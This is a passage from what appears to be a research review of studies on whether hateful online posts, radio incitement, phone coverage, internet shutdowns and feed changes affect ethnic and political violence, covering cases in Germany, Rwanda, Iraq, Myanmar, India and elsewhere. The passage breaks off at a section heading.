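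The FBI's hate crime figures are probably far too low, since police must find enough evidence of bias before they record one. The undercount would distort the comparison if victims in counties with more Twitter use had become more willing to report. A national survey of crime victims suggests that willingness to report did not change much around Trump's rise, though Müller and Schwarz call this evidence only broadly indicative.

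They also looked at Trump's own tweets, which predicted anti-Muslim hate crimes in the following days once his campaign had begun. Because news about Muslims could prompt both the tweets and the crimes, they used the days he played golf to isolate the effect of the tweets. He played on more than 90 days in 2017. On those days he tweeted about as often as usual but wrote more about Muslims and the media, and less about policy. Golf has no obvious way of causing hate crimes except through what he tweeted. Golf days tend to fall at weekends, so the method depends on properly controlling for the weekly pattern of hate crime.

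The tweets associated with Trump's golf days predicted more hate crimes and more mentions of Muslims on cable news, particularly Fox News. Some attackers may therefore have heard his message on television. But the increase in hate crimes in the days after his tweets came mainly from counties with many Twitter users, which suggests that the platform itself mattered. Müller and Schwarz (2023) kept these conclusions in the published version. The findings are weak evidence about low-effort incitement by ordinary people, since a president's tweets reach a huge audience because of who he is.

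Bursztyn, Egorov and colleagues (2019), in *Social Media and Xenophobia*, used similar chance variation in Russia. The founder of VKontakte, the country's most popular social network, first spread it among his fellow students in St Petersburg. Cities that happened to send more students to his university while he was there adopted the network earlier and more widely. The paper found that wider use of VKontakte led to more ethnic hate crimes, but only in cities where nationalist sentiment was strong before the network arrived.

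The American study found a milder version of this, with Twitter having a stronger effect in counties where hate crimes were already frequent. Both results fit Benesch's claim that dangerous speech needs a susceptible audience. They also fit Müller and Schwarz's claim about Germany that social media does not create attacks "out of thin air" but spreads hatred that has other sources. A national average effect can therefore mislead, because it may combine a large effect in some cities with none in others.

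Like the German law, VKontakte affected crimes by several people more than crimes by one person. The Russian researchers also found that social media had made young and less educated people more xenophobic, whereas surveys in Germany showed no change in attitudes after the law. The length of exposure may explain the difference. Russians had used VKontakte for years, while the German surveys compared 2016 with 2018, the year the fines began.

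### The German law as a price on incitement

Platform adoption and outages provide little evidence about the burden of posting on users. The fines under NetzDG provide more. Jiménez Durán and colleagues treat these fines as a tax on platforms. Users bear some of the burden, because a platform that deletes more posts wastes more of the effort users put into writing them.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the law led platforms to delete an extra fifth of hateful posts. Authors would then need to write five posts to keep four online, so each surviving post would take 25 per cent more effort. If attacks in the whole country fell by 5 per cent as a result, the cross-price elasticity would be about −0.2, which would make posts and attacks weak complements. The real values are unknown. The study's estimate of a 1 per cent fall is a difference between towns, so it leaves out any fall they all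 shared.

The study's Twitter data include only tweets that still exist, so the average tweet would become less toxic whether Twitter deleted the worst ones or people wrote fewer of them. Deletion reduces exposure to toxic tweets, but only a fall in the number written would show that the law deterred people. The number of German tweets about refugees did not fall after the law, so the law apparently did not make people avoid the subject. The toxicity of refugee tweets by followers of the AfD fell by only 5 per cent, compared with 19 per cent for the users who had been most toxic before. People with a strong political commitment may be less willing to moderate their language.

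The law also tests the venting hypothesis over a longer period than the outages do. If hateful posts were an outlet for frustration, the law should have increased attacks most where AfD followers had posted most. Instead, attacks fell by an additional half a percentage point for each standard deviation increase in posts per follower. The data run to the end of 2019, so there was time for frustration to build up. However, the law covered only platforms with more than two million registered users in Germany, so anyone who needed an outlet could use a smaller platform.

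The law also increased the number of platform users by about 8 per cent, perhaps because the platforms had become more pleasant. Some of the fall in attacks could therefore have come from people spending more time online, and not from less incitement, a possibility the study does not discuss. If so, other crimes should have fallen too. In their 2022 draft, Jiménez Durán and colleagues found no significant reduction in theft or drug crime in towns with many AfD followers, which makes this explanation less likely.

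A more serious worry is that attacks on refugees were falling anyway. They had peaked in early 2016, and towns where they had risen unusually high had further to fall. The researchers answer that towns with many and few AfD followers had similar trends before the law. They also compared hate crimes in Germany with a weighted average of 21 other countries, which had followed the same path as Germany before the law, and estimated about 250 fewer hate crimes a year in Germany. That comparison is less convincing than the one between towns, because Germany had taken in over 1.3 million refugees in two years, and hate crimes might have fallen afterwards in a way that the other countries could not predict.

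The law no longer operates in its original form. HateAid, a German organisation that supports victims of online abuse, explains in *Mixed feelings* (2024) that the EU's Digital Services Act is replacing it. *Online Hate Speech, Offline Harm, and the Case for Content Moderation* (Müller and Schwarz, 2025) suggests that platforms could use language models to soften hateful posts instead of deleting them. If users could write whatever they liked but readers saw only the milder version, people could still vent but would spread less incitement. This would also help researchers separate the effects of venting and incitement.

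### Parler and unrest in American counties

The sociologist Daniel Karell argues that research has paid too much attention to rare and dramatic attacks. In *Online Extremism and Offline Harm*, an essay for the Social Science Research Council, he describes a study he did with Andrew Linke and Edward Holland on Parler, a social network popular with the American right. They matched activity on Parler with nearly 2,000 smaller events in 2020 and early 2021, such as a fistfight between militia members and counter-protesters at Stone Mountain in Georgia. Counties with more Parler activity in one month had more right-wing unrest in the next.

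This result concerns the order in which posts and events occurred, and it has the same weaknesses as the London studies. In 2020 the pandemic, the protests over police violence and a presidential election all led Americans to post and to take to the streets. A county where local tensions were rising might have had more posts in June and more fights in July without one leading to the other. Some of the events were also nonviolent. The study's advantage is that it covers clashes that are common enough to count and that hate crime records would mostly miss.

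Karell and his colleagues found very little talk of coordination on Parler. He thinks social media works mainly by changing what people consider acceptable, which makes those with extreme views readier to act on them. He also argues that hate crimes follow tweets too quickly for anyone to have organised them. But people can coordinate quickly, as at Rainpada, in India, where the crowd gathered within an hour or two. Parler's users could also have planned events in private chats.

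The larger effect on group attacks in Germany and Russia suggests coordination, but a change in norms could also explain it. Someone who thinks an attack has become acceptable may find it easier to persuade friends to join.

### Violent films and the same evening

The best measurement of displacement comes from cinema. *Does Movie Violence Increase Violent Crime?* (Dahl and DellaVigna, 2009) compared the audiences of American films from 1995 to 2004 with assaults on the same day. For every additional million people who watched a violent film, violent crime fell by 1.1 to 1.3 per cent between 6 p.m. and midnight, and by even more between midnight and 6 a.m., after the films had ended.

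Assaults fell during the evening because people were in the cinema instead of in places where they could get into fights. Violent films also attract an unusually large share of the people who might otherwise fight. The researchers attribute the later fall partly to cinema-goers having drunk less that evening. They estimate that violent films prevented almost 1,000 assaults on an average weekend.

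Müller and Schwarz note the contrast with laboratory experiments, in which violent films can make people more aggressive. Both groups in a laboratory spend the same amount of time in a room and differ only in what they watch, whereas the alternative to a violent film in a city may be a night in a bar. The film might still have made its audience slightly more aggressive than a gentle film would have, but much less dangerous than a night in a bar would have.

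Online incitement could displace violence the same way, if people who read it would otherwise be out drinking. But an ordinary assault often depends on a chance meeting, and a quiet Saturday removes the opportunity, whereas someone who wants to burn down a refugee hostel can wait a day. A cinema also keeps its audience in their seats, while people can carry a phone into the street and use it to call others.

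The short horizon matters because the two effects may work at different speeds. Time at a screen displaces other activities only while it lasts, but changes in norms or attitudes can build up with repeated exposure. Dahl and DellaVigna found no effect on crime in the three weeks after a film, and their method could not measure effects over years. Suppose a hateful feed keeps enough people at home to reduce attacks by 1 per cent every week, but each week of reading also permanently adds 0.1 per cent to attacks. A study of the first month would find fewer attacks. The two effects would cancel out after ten weeks, and after a year attacks would be about 4 per cent higher.

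## Signal coverage, internet access and shutdowns

Unlike a film screening, a radio transmitter or phone mast changes what a whole district can hear and say for years. Coverage also depends on terrain and distance from the transmitter, which often have nothing to do with local politics, so researchers can compare places that have a signal with similar places that do not. However, a signal usually carries every kind of message at once, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of incitement. Rwandan radio in 1994 is a partial exception, because one station called for killing and another was far milder.

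### Hate radio and the hills of Rwanda

Militias, soldiers and ordinary civilians killed at least 500,000 Tutsi in Rwanda between April and July 1994. The radio station RTLM urged them on, broadcasting from a strong transmitter on Mount Muhe in the north-west and a weak one in the capital, Kigali. Yanagizawa-Drott (2014) estimated in *Propaganda and Conflict* how many people joined the killing because of the broadcasts.

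Simply comparing villages near and far from a transmitter would mislead. RTLM's founders probably placed the transmitters to reach as many Hutu as possible, and the north, where reception was better, had fewer Tutsi to attack. Yanagizawa-Drott used the hills instead. A hill between a transmitter and a village weakens or blocks the signal, so he combined the transmitters' positions and power with a terrain map to predict reception for every 90-metre square of the country. From this he worked out what share of each village had a signal. He then estimated

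log(participants) = β × share of village with a signal + commune effect + controls

The commune is the administrative unit above the village, so the commune effect limits his comparisons to nearby villages. The controls remove differences in distance from the transmitter, altitude and ruggedness. The remaining variation in reception depends mostly on whether a hill happened to block the signal. Villages with better reception did not differ measurably in the other characteristics he observed.

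Yanagizawa-Drott measured participation in the Rwandan genocide by the number of people later prosecuted in local genocide courts. These courts prosecuted about 77,000 people for organised violence, mainly by militias, and 432,000 for violence as individuals. A village with radio coverage one standard deviation higher had 12 to 13 per cent more participants. Coverage in neighbouring villages also increased militia violence. Counting both effects, he attributes about 51,000 participants, or 10 per cent of the total, to the station.

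Militias account for a disproportionate share of the participation attributed to the station. It brought in about 6,000 militia participants directly and 16,000 through neighbouring villages, together more than a quarter of everyone prosecuted for organised violence. The remaining 29,000 or so participants are about 7 per cent of those prosecuted for individual violence. Interviews with perpetrators suggest that the broadcasts persuaded a few local leaders, who then recruited face to face in nearby villages. A study that ignored this recruitment would have understated the station's effect by treating villages without a signal as untouched.

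Signal coverage of Radio Rwanda, the government's older and much less extreme station, had no effect on violence. This suggests that the content mattered, because both stations should have had an effect if merely having something to listen to had changed behaviour.

However, people in villages inside the signal area did not necessarily listen. Only about a third of households owned a radio, and nobody recorded who tuned in to RTLM. Prosecutions are also an imperfect count of killers, since some courts may have pursued suspects harder than others. These problems would create a false effect only if they varied with the hills, but both make the figure of 51,000 less exact.

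Besides spreading hatred, RTLM's presenters told listeners that the government would not punish them for killing Tutsi, and that Hutu who refused to take part were accomplices of the enemy. Such messages make people less afraid to take part and more afraid to refuse. Listeners had reason to believe them because the station spoke for the people in power, whereas someone posting anonymously cannot credibly promise impunity. The estimate therefore measures the effect of a government's incitement during a genocide already under way. Even then, about nine-tenths of the participants would have taken part without the station, which fits Straus's conclusion from his interviews that radio could not explain most of the killing.

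### Phones for organisers and for informants

Unlike radio, mobile phones allow two-way communication. People can use them to coordinate an attack or to report one, so a new phone mast could increase or reduce violence.

Pierskalla and Hollenbach (2013), in *Technology and Collective Action*, divided Africa into squares 55 kilometres wide and found that those with mobile coverage in 2007 were more likely to have organised armed conflict in 2008. An otherwise average square without coverage had about a 1 per cent chance of conflict. Coverage added about half a percentage point in the simplest model, and between one and three points in models that allowed for differences between countries.

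They argue that rebellion is hard to organise because fighters bear the risk while everyone who dislikes the government shares the benefit, so each person has a reason to leave the fighting to others. Phones help commanders check on their men, keep scattered units in touch and time attacks across long distances. Many parts of Africa had never had landlines, so mobile coverage often gave people their first way to talk to someone far away.

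Conflict can also affect where companies build masts. To deal with this, Pierskalla and Hollenbach used differences in the quality of countries' regulation, which they thought unlikely to affect conflict except through its influence on how much coverage private companies provide. This method gave an effect of 18 to 29 percentage points, compared with less than three in their ordinary model with country effects. A gap this large suggests that regulation is related to conflict in other ways and that the smaller estimates are more believable.

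*Is the Phone Mightier Than the Sword?* (Shapiro and Weidmann, 2015) found the opposite in Iraq, where attacks fell after mobile coverage expanded. Less than 10 per cent of Iraqis lived within reach of a mobile signal at the start of 2004, but by early 2009 one company, Zain, had more than 10 million subscribers. Shapiro and Weidmann matched the dates and locations of Zain's masts with about 169,000 attacks logged by Coalition forces. A one-standard-deviation increase in the number of masts added in a district was followed by about 10 per cent fewer attacks the next month. The effect faded after about two months.

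They also compared masts that extended coverage to new areas with masts that only added capacity where phones already worked. In the 120 days after a mast went on air, attacks fell only around those that extended coverage, by about 40 per cent of the average level. If companies had built masts wherever fighting was about to die down, attacks should have fallen around both kinds. Engineers who built the network said that land title disputes and slow officials, more than fighting, determined when each mast went up.

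Shapiro and Weidmann think attacks fell around individual phone masts mainly because phones made informing safer. An Iraqi who disliked the insurgents could text a tip from home without anyone seeing him talk to a soldier. American forces also tracked insurgents by their phones, but the commanders they tracked operated over wide areas, so this should have reduced attacks across whole districts. The fall around individual masts suggests that residents were reporting what they saw. Violence also fell most in Sunni areas, where the Coalition had the most trouble finding informants by other means.

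Roadside bombs, which neighbours might notice someone planting, fell most. Mortar and rocket attacks, which insurgents can launch from a distance, rose around the masts that brought substantial new coverage, though this rise was only about a quarter the size of the fall in bombs. Insurgents therefore seem to have replaced one kind of force with another, rather than replacing force with speech, once civilians could communicate more easily.

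Better reporting might explain part of the African result. Shapiro and Weidmann point out that news of a killing is more likely to reach a journalist when people nearby have phones, so coverage can raise the number of recorded killings even if it causes none. Reports also tend to give the nearest city as the location, and cities get masts first, so some violence may be wrongly placed in areas with coverage. By their calculation, reporting bias would have to be implausibly large to explain the whole result, but the true effect is probably substantially smaller than the published one. Pierskalla and Hollenbach obtained similar results when they used only precisely located events, which addresses the location problem but not the unreported killings. The Iraqi data came from soldiers' own reports of attacks on them, which did not depend on civilians having phones.

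Both results could still be right, because a tip is useful only if the authorities can act on it. The Coalition could raid a house within hours, while many African governments could not. Armed groups disagreed about who gained from phone coverage. Shapiro and Siegel note in *Coordination and security* that insurgents in Afghanistan and India attacked phone networks, while those in Iraq threatened companies that did not maintain them well enough. The Taliban ordered companies to switch off masts at night to stop villagers calling in tips.

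These findings apply only loosely to incitement. Shapiro and Weidmann excluded attacks that they could identify as aimed at civilians, so their result is weak evidence about sectarian killing. Informing also depends on witnesses who want to stop the attackers, so more phones may produce few tips where most of a village approves of attacking a minority. At Rainpada a mason did phone the police, but by his account they took nearly two hours to come.

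### Coverage and conflict in Myanmar

SIM cards in Myanmar cost up to $2,000 before 2013. Their price then collapsed, which changed the cost of communication more sharply than anything in Iraq or most of Africa. In *Information and Communication Technology and Ethnic Conflict in Myanmar*, Bergren and Bailard expected that ethnic minorities would use cheap phones to organise more attacks on the state. They compared groups whose territories had more or less coverage, before and after phones became affordable. They found only marginal support for the prediction, and more coverage was more often associated with less violence. That result concerns rebels fighting the government, not the army's 2017 campaign against the Rohingya.

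Most people in Myanmar used the internet mainly through Facebook, so phone coverage can also serve as a proxy for access to the platform. Tähtinen (2021), in *When Facebook is the internet*, combined differences in coverage with a sudden change in Facebook's availability and found that access reduced conflict on average, but may have escalated it where ethnic tensions were particularly high. The abstract of the newer version, Tähtinen (2024), no longer mentions the average reduction. It reports no link between access and a higher probability or intensity of conflict, except for suggestive evidence of a slightly higher probability in the Rohingya crisis.

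*Online speech and communal conflict* (Schutte, Karell and Barrett, 2025) cites the journal article for an overall reduction in conflict, which matches the 2021 draft better than the 2024 abstract. The versions agree that if Facebook access increased conflict anywhere in Myanmar, it did so where hostility to a minority was already intense. Bursztyn and colleagues found the same pattern in Russian cities with strong nationalist sentiment.

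*Social media alone isn't making us more intolerant*, from IGCC, a University of California research institute, reports that, in a survey comparison, Facebook users in Myanmar were less intolerant than people offline. This complicates the idea that Facebook made the whole country more hostile. Early users may have been younger, richer or better educated, and so more tolerant before they joined. The comparison therefore cannot show that Facebook made anyone more tolerant, but it counts against the assumption that its users were the country's most intolerant people.

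None of these studies isolates incitement, because access brings other things as well. Roughly,

effect of access = incitement + coordination of attacks − calming messages − tips to the police − time at a screen

Suppose, with invented numbers, that access raises violence by 6 per cent through incitement and 3 per cent through easier coordination, but lowers it by 4 per cent through calming messages, 3 per cent through tips and 2 per cent through time spent at a screen. A study would correctly find that access had no net effect, even though incitement increased violence. If the amount of incitement then doubled and nothing else changed, violence would rise by about 6 per cent. Most of RTLM's effect in Rwanda came through incitement and coordination, which is partly why it looks so different from the results for phones.

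The distinction also affects the cross-price elasticity. Cheap SIM cards lower the cost of threats, but also of warnings, apologies and calls to the police. A technology that made only incitement cheaper would lack those benefits, so results for phones may understate the danger of such a technology.

### Hostile and calming hashtags in India

Separating the terms requires data on what people posted. Schutte and colleagues analysed 22.4 million posts from Koo, a Twitter-like Indian network that shut down in 2024. Koo became popular with Hindu nationalists after ministers from the ruling Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) endorsed it in February 2021. The researchers followed two sets of hashtags.

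One set contained "Jai Shri Ram" ("Glory to Lord Ram"). Many Indians use the phrase as a peaceful expression of devotion, but it became a political slogan after Hindu activists demolished a sixteenth-century mosque at Ayodhya in 1992. Attackers have since shouted it while assaulting Muslims. The other set referred to Kabir, a fifteenth-century saint whose ideas are compatible with both Hinduism and Islam. People use his name to call for harmony between the two.

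For each day from 1 September 2020 to 13 February 2022, the researchers calculated what share of Hindi-language posts, likes and shares on Koo used each set. They compared these shares with the next day's attacks on Muslims and Christians in the ten mainly Hindi-speaking states, using records from the Indian organisation Documentation of the Oppressed. Their preferred model removes lasting differences between states and anything that affected all states in a given week. In that model, greater use of the slogan was associated with more attacks the next day (coefficient 0.163), and more references to Kabir were associated with fewer (−0.489).

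There were 99 attacks in about 5,300 combinations of state and day, or one in every 54. For a rise of one percentage point in the slogan's share of activity, the coefficient implies 0.0016 more attacks per state per day, about 9 per cent of the average. A one-point rise in Kabir's share implies about 26 per cent fewer attacks. Kabir posts were rarer, so a one-point rise was a much larger change for them.

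The researchers ran several checks:

- They reversed the order and found that attacks did not predict later hashtags. This differs from the London study in which anti-Islamic posts followed incidents.
- They replaced the hashtags with ones about cricket, which also excite many Indians but should not lead to attacks on minorities, and found no link.
- They split the period at the BJP's endorsement. The links appeared only afterwards, when more of the likely attackers were on Koo.
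- They found that the links disappeared on days when internet outages affected many districts in a state.

The outage test is the most informative, because a newspaper report or national mood that prompted both posts and attacks should still have had its effect when the internet was down. It is also the test most limited by small numbers. Few of the 99 attacks can have occurred in states with widespread outages, and a link can disappear from the estimates simply because too little data is left to detect it. The same applies to the months before the endorsement, which make up less than a third of the study period. Some recorded incidents involved harassment or intimidation but no physical violence.

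The design compares days much more than places. The hashtag shares appear to be a single daily series for the whole Hindi-speaking region, so Uttar Pradesh and a quiet neighbouring state have the same value on any given day. Controlling for the week removes slow changes such as the pandemic, but not the effects of a one-day event. A festival in honour of Ram would increase use of the slogan, and its processions might lead to fights whether or not anyone posted. The cricket test cannot rule this out, since cricket matches don't involve religious processions. District-level data, with posts located by district, would provide a much stronger test.

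Schutte and colleagues do not claim to have proved causation. The result for Kabir is the weaker of the two. It was not significant in the simplest model, and it lost significance when they extended the data to December 2022, although it stayed negative. Kabir's admirers may also post more on days when tension is low for other reasons. Still, the study is one of the few attempts to measure calming speech, and it suggests that studies which count only hostile posts miss speech that may reduce violence.

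The slogan posts were mostly positive and would not count as hate speech. A moderator who deleted only insults and threats would leave them up, and a fact-checker would not flag them because a declaration of faith is not a factual claim. In Benesch's terms, the danger would come more from the context and the audience than from the words.

### Whether shutdowns reduce violence

Governments imposed nearly 300 internet shutdowns in 54 countries in 2024, according to figures Fertig cites in *Technology of liberation or control?*, and often justified them as a way to prevent unrest. It is hard to tell whether shutdowns work because governments tend to cut the internet where they expect trouble. Violence may be high during a shutdown because officials correctly expected it, or fall afterwards because they also sent more police. Accidental failures, like those in the German study, do not have this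 problem.

Myanmar's 2021 shutdown comes closer to a fair test. Six weeks after the February coup, the military ordered operators to block all mobile data nationwide. The generals therefore did not choose which townships to target, but the order cut off far more people in some townships than in others. Fertig estimated how many people in each township had a reliable connection, using the same type of signal-strength model as the one for Rwandan radio. He then compared changes in protests and violence between more and less connected townships, using ACLED's records and more than 17 million Facebook posts.

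During the shutdown, daily Facebook posts fell by more than half and protests by about 25 per cent. For each additional 10,000 connected people in a township, protests fell by a further 8 to 9 per cent. Violent events, such as armed clashes and attacks on civilians, showed no corresponding change. The shutdown apparently hampered peaceful opposition without reducing violence, or increasing it as might happen if people who could no longer organise a march turned to force.

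Two things limit that conclusion. Because of how ACLED classifies riots, a fall in rioting might appear as fewer protests rather than fewer violent events. The army could also have cracked down harder in well-connected cities that month, in which case fear of soldiers would account for some of the drop in protests.

The effect disappeared within a year. During later shutdowns, Facebook activity again fell most in well-connected townships, but protests no longer did. By then the authorities were arresting people for political posts, and supporters of the military were flooding Facebook with propaganda and threats. Fertig thinks the military's opponents had stopped discussing politics on Facebook, so cutting the connection removed little that helped them organise.

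*Technology of Liberation or Control?*, a summary of Fertig's research by Innovations for Poverty Action, reports that internet access in Myanmar is associated with more political violence and more military control in the long run. This result is harder to interpret than the shutdown, since connected places differ from unconnected ones in wealth, terrain and military importance. Still, the absence of an effect over a few weeks cannot settle what effect years of access have.

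The Indian study tells us less about shutdowns than it first appears to. The researchers left out shutdowns that officials ordered because of tension between religious groups, which are the ones governments defend as preventing violence. They also reported that the link between hashtags and attacks disappeared in outages, not that outages made attacks less common. Those are different findings, because an outage silences both kinds of hashtag. If the coefficients were causal, the change in attacks would be

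change in attacks = 0.489 × Kabir share − 0.163 × slogan share

An outage would then reduce attacks only if the slogan had more than three times Kabir's share of activity. With invented shares of 6 per cent for the slogan and 1 per cent for Kabir, attacks would fall by about a quarter. If the slogan's share were only 2 per cent, they would rise by about 9 per cent. The effect of the same shutdown order could therefore change from week to week, depending on what people would have posted.

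Blocking mobile data also leaves ordinary calls and text messages working. A block would do little to stop a crowd like the one at Rainpada, whose members already believed the rumour and could summon people from nearby villages without mobile data. It would be more useful against a new video that most people had not yet seen, but officials would have to act before the video spread, and a false rumour is often hard to recognise as dangerous until someone has acted on it.

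## Experiments that change what people see online

People choose which platforms to join and whom to follow, so those who see many hostile posts already differ from those who see few. Surveys that link social media to political hostility may reflect this self-selection or some unmeasured cause, as *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* points out. Researchers who study a phone mast or a shutdown rely on a comparison they did not create, and have to argue that nothing else differed between the places. In an experiment, researchers assign people to groups at random, so any differences between the groups at the start are due to chance.

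Researchers cannot ethically show people incitement to see whether they attack anyone. They can take hostile material away, as several teams have done, but attacks are too rare to count among volunteers. At the rate in Germany's log of anti-refugee incidents, and assuming one attacker per incident, 10,000 people would be expected to commit about 0.1 attacks in six months. Experiments therefore measure feelings, beliefs and support for violence.

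### Leaving Facebook in Bosnia and Cyprus

*Testing the effects of Facebook usage in an ethnically polarized setting* (Asimovic, Nagler and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in Bosnia and Herzegovina, where Bosniaks, Serbs and Croats fought a war in the 1990s. The researchers recruited Facebook users through advertisements and randomly chose who would deactivate their accounts from 7 to 14 July 2019. That week included the commemoration of the Srebrenica genocide on 11 July, when people discuss the war far more than usual. A script checked twice a day that the accounts stayed closed, and more than 98 per cent of those assigned to deactivate complied. The final survey was completed by 353 people, 159 who had left Facebook and 194 who had stayed.

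People who left felt colder towards other ethnic groups than people who stayed, although the researchers had predicted the opposite. Their score on an index of regard for other groups, which included a feeling thermometer and willingness to cooperate, was 0.24 standard deviations lower. Allowing for the margin of error, the real difference could be anywhere from slight (about 0.03) to considerable (about 0.45).

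Asimovic and colleagues think the explanation lies in what people did instead of using Facebook. Those who left most often said they had spent more time with friends and family. In a town where nearly everyone belongs to one ethnic group, that probably meant discussing the war only with their own side, whereas on Facebook they might have come across friends of friends from other groups. Consistent with this, regard for other groups fell clearly among people in ethnically uniform towns but did not change in mixed ones.

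The team decided to compare towns only after seeing the surprising result. They also tested a rival explanation, that Facebook was full of appeals for reconciliation that week, but found that the most popular news pages mostly stressed divisions.

Dropout is a further concern, since about 60 per cent of those assigned to leave Facebook finished the study, compared with about 75 per cent of those assigned to stay. The dropouts looked similar on the characteristics the team recorded, but may have differed on others. Asimovic and colleagues also suspect that people who actively spread hatred on Facebook, the users who matter most here, would not have signed up for a study by an American university.

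Venting is a poor explanation for why people who could no longer post became more hostile. Their anxiety fell by 0.37 standard deviations, which is odd if they had lost an outlet, and venting does not explain why only people in ethnically uniform towns changed. The study of violent films in American cinemas is a better comparison, because in both cases time at a screen replaced something worse, which was a night in a bar for filmgoers and an evening with one's own ethnic group for people online.

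Ašimović, Nagler and Tucker (2023), in *Replicating the Effects of Facebook Deactivation in an Ethnically Polarized Setting*, used the same design in Cyprus but, unlike the Bosnian study, found that deactivating Facebook had no overall effect on attitudes toward the other ethnic group. As in Bosnia, the effect depended on how ethnically mixed people's offline surroundings were, but only among the 2021 participants.

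The Cyprus result does not refute the Bosnian one. If leaving Facebook lowers regard by 0.24 standard deviations, a second study as large and as precise as the first would still fail to detect the effect more than a third of the time. But small studies that report large effects tend to overstate them, so the typical effect is probably closer to zero than to 0.24. *Testing the Causal Impact of Social Media Reduction Around the Globe*, by Rathje, Asimovic and colleagues, describes a planned experiment in 23 countries that should give a more precise estimate.

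### Cutting back on WhatsApp

WhatsApp, which carried many of the rumours behind the Indian lynchings, has no feed. Users spread material by forwarding it, often as videos or pictures with no sign of who made them. Ventura, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Misinformation Beyond Traditional Feeds*, studied more than 700 users in Brazil before the 2022 presidential election. They asked a randomly chosen group to turn off automatic downloads of videos, pictures and audio for three weeks and not to open any.

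Afterwards this group remembered fewer of the false rumours that had circulated, by 0.38 standard deviations, and also remembered less true news, though that drop was smaller. On average, they were no less polarised and no better at telling true stories from false ones. But people who had been receiving political material several times a day became better at spotting false rumours, while people who had rarely received any became worse.

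Majumdar, Ventura and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Social Media Usage During Elections*, ran a larger version before the 2024 elections in India, South Africa and Brazil, and 2,220 people finished it, 653 of them in India. For four weeks, some participants avoided videos and pictures on WhatsApp and others kept to a daily time limit, which was five minutes according to the team's slides and ten according to the paper's abstract. Participants saw fewer false rumours and less abusive political talk, but also less news. Their feelings about other parties and other ethnic or religious groups did not change.

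These experiments changed what scattered individuals saw, while their families and neighbours went on using WhatsApp as before. Incitement also spreads by word of mouth, as it did at Rainpada and between neighbouring villages in Rwanda, so participants could still hear it from people around them. The experiments therefore probably understate the effect of a whole district seeing less incitement.

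*The Effect of Social Media on Voters* (Carney, 2023) tested adding messages instead of removing them. During an election in Tamil Nadu, Carney randomly invited people to join WhatsApp groups run by political parties. Those who joined became better at telling true news from false, and their preferences moved towards the party behind the group. A party's group pushes people in one direction, so it is closer to an organised campaign of incitement than cutting back on WhatsApp is. Cutting back removes messages from every side, and their effects may largely cancel out.

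### Changing the feed

Other researchers leave people on a platform and change what it shows them. For *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, Kalra (2025) worked with an Indian platform similar to TikTok that has about 200 million users. The platform replaced the personalised feeds of 2 million randomly chosen users with a random selection of posts, while another 6 million users kept their usual feeds. Kalra then used software to identify "toxic" posts, meaning those that abused or threatened Muslims.

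Over a month, users with random feeds saw 27 per cent fewer toxic posts than the control group and shared 20 per cent fewer. But they were 18 per cent more likely to share a toxic post when they saw one, because the users most interested in toxic posts went looking for them. These users also spent less time on the platform and reported spending more time on other apps. In a survey of more than 8,000 users, political attitudes were the same in both groups, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out a difference of five percentage points.

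Users who had previously seen very little toxic material are perhaps more informative about the effect of making incitement easier to spread, because a random feed showed them more of it, about 13 toxic posts in the month instead of 10. They did not share any more than before. Kalra fitted a model to the data and estimated that a 1 per cent change in exposure to toxic posts changes sharing by only 0.16 per cent. If that is right, one hateful post does not lead to a long series of others among people who had no interest in them. But three extra posts in a month is a small increase, and thirty might have a larger effect.

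Most feed experiments in the United States have also found no effect on political attitudes. Polarisation did not change when researchers working with Meta reduced reshared posts, showed fewer posts from like-minded sources or restored the chronological feed. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), however, found a small change in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. They gave 9,386 Americans a browser extension and randomly assigned them either to their normal feeds or to one of five altered versions on Facebook, Reddit and X. The experiment ran from September 2024 to February 2025, through a presidential election. One version replaced some political posts with others that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to value.

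Across the five versions, an index of hostility to the other party's supporters fell by 0.03 standard deviations. On a 100-point thermometer, the gap between people's feelings about the two parties narrowed by about 1.5 points, which would undo roughly two and a half years of its long-run rise in the United States. Participants' support for partisan violence did not change, and neither did their estimates of others' support for it.

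This is some of the most direct experimental evidence on whether feeds affect support for violence, but it is a weak test. Hostility changed so little that any effect on support for violence would probably have been too small to detect. The extension also worked only on desktop computers, so participants still saw their normal feeds on their phones.

### Rumours and corrections

Experiments that remove material cannot show what a particular message does. In *Beyond Hate Speech* (2025), Mjelva, Schutte and colleagues showed online rumours to 3,075 Hindu social media users in India. To keep the experiment ethical, they chose very mild rumours, followed them with fact-checks and explained the study to participants at the end. Still, the rumours changed how participants felt about entire groups and strengthened emotions linked to conflict. The effect was greater when the message also described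 an injustice.

Like the slogan posts on Koo, these messages were not hate speech. The researchers corrected the rumours immediately, so they could not observe how long the feelings would have lasted. Real rumours are often harsher and come from friends, and nobody corrects them that quickly. But people might scroll past a rumour on their phones, whereas participants in an experiment read what the researchers give them.

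Badrinathan, Chauchard and Siddiqui (2024), in *Misinformation and Support for Vigilantism*, tested whether correcting a rumour reduces support for the violence that followed it. In late 2022 they interviewed 1,800 Hindus in western Uttar Pradesh, India, and 1,500 people in Punjab, Pakistan. Respondents listened through headphones to three news reports, each about a mob that attacked someone after a rumour spread on social media. In India the rumours were about the transport of cow meat, the abduction of a Hindu woman by a Muslim man, and the spread of Covid-19 by Muslims. In Pakistan all three were about insults to Islam.

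Some reports, chosen at random, added that journalists from several television channels had investigated the rumour and found it baseless. Respondents then rated on a ten-point scale how strongly they supported the mob and how strongly they thought their neighbours would. They also said whether they thought the rumour was true and whether the attackers deserved punishment.

The correction reduced support for the violence by 8 to 10 per cent in India and by 17 to 19 per cent in Pakistan. It also made people more willing to see the attackers punished. It worked as well on people who distrusted the minority as on people who did not. Hearing that the police had arrested the attackers made no consistent difference. A message from Imran Khan, Pakistan's former prime minister, against taking the law into one's own hands reduced support in Pakistan, but a similar message from Narendra Modi, India's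 prime minister, did not reduce it in India.

Correcting rumours about cow meat persuaded some Indians that the rumours were false but did not reduce their support for the attack. Correcting the other rumours reduced both belief and support, as we would expect if people backed the mob partly because they thought its victim was guilty. Badrinathan and colleagues say they cannot tell from their design whether rumours lead people to support violence or only give them a pretext for it. For rumours about cow meat, a pretext looks more likely. If so, making these rumours easier to spread would add little violence, because the attackers would find another excuse.

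The study used an unusually thorough correction and measured opinions immediately afterward. It tested approval of attacks that had already happened. Such approval matters for whether attackers go unpunished, but a correction that takes journalists a month to produce comes too late to stop the attack.

### From attitudes to acts

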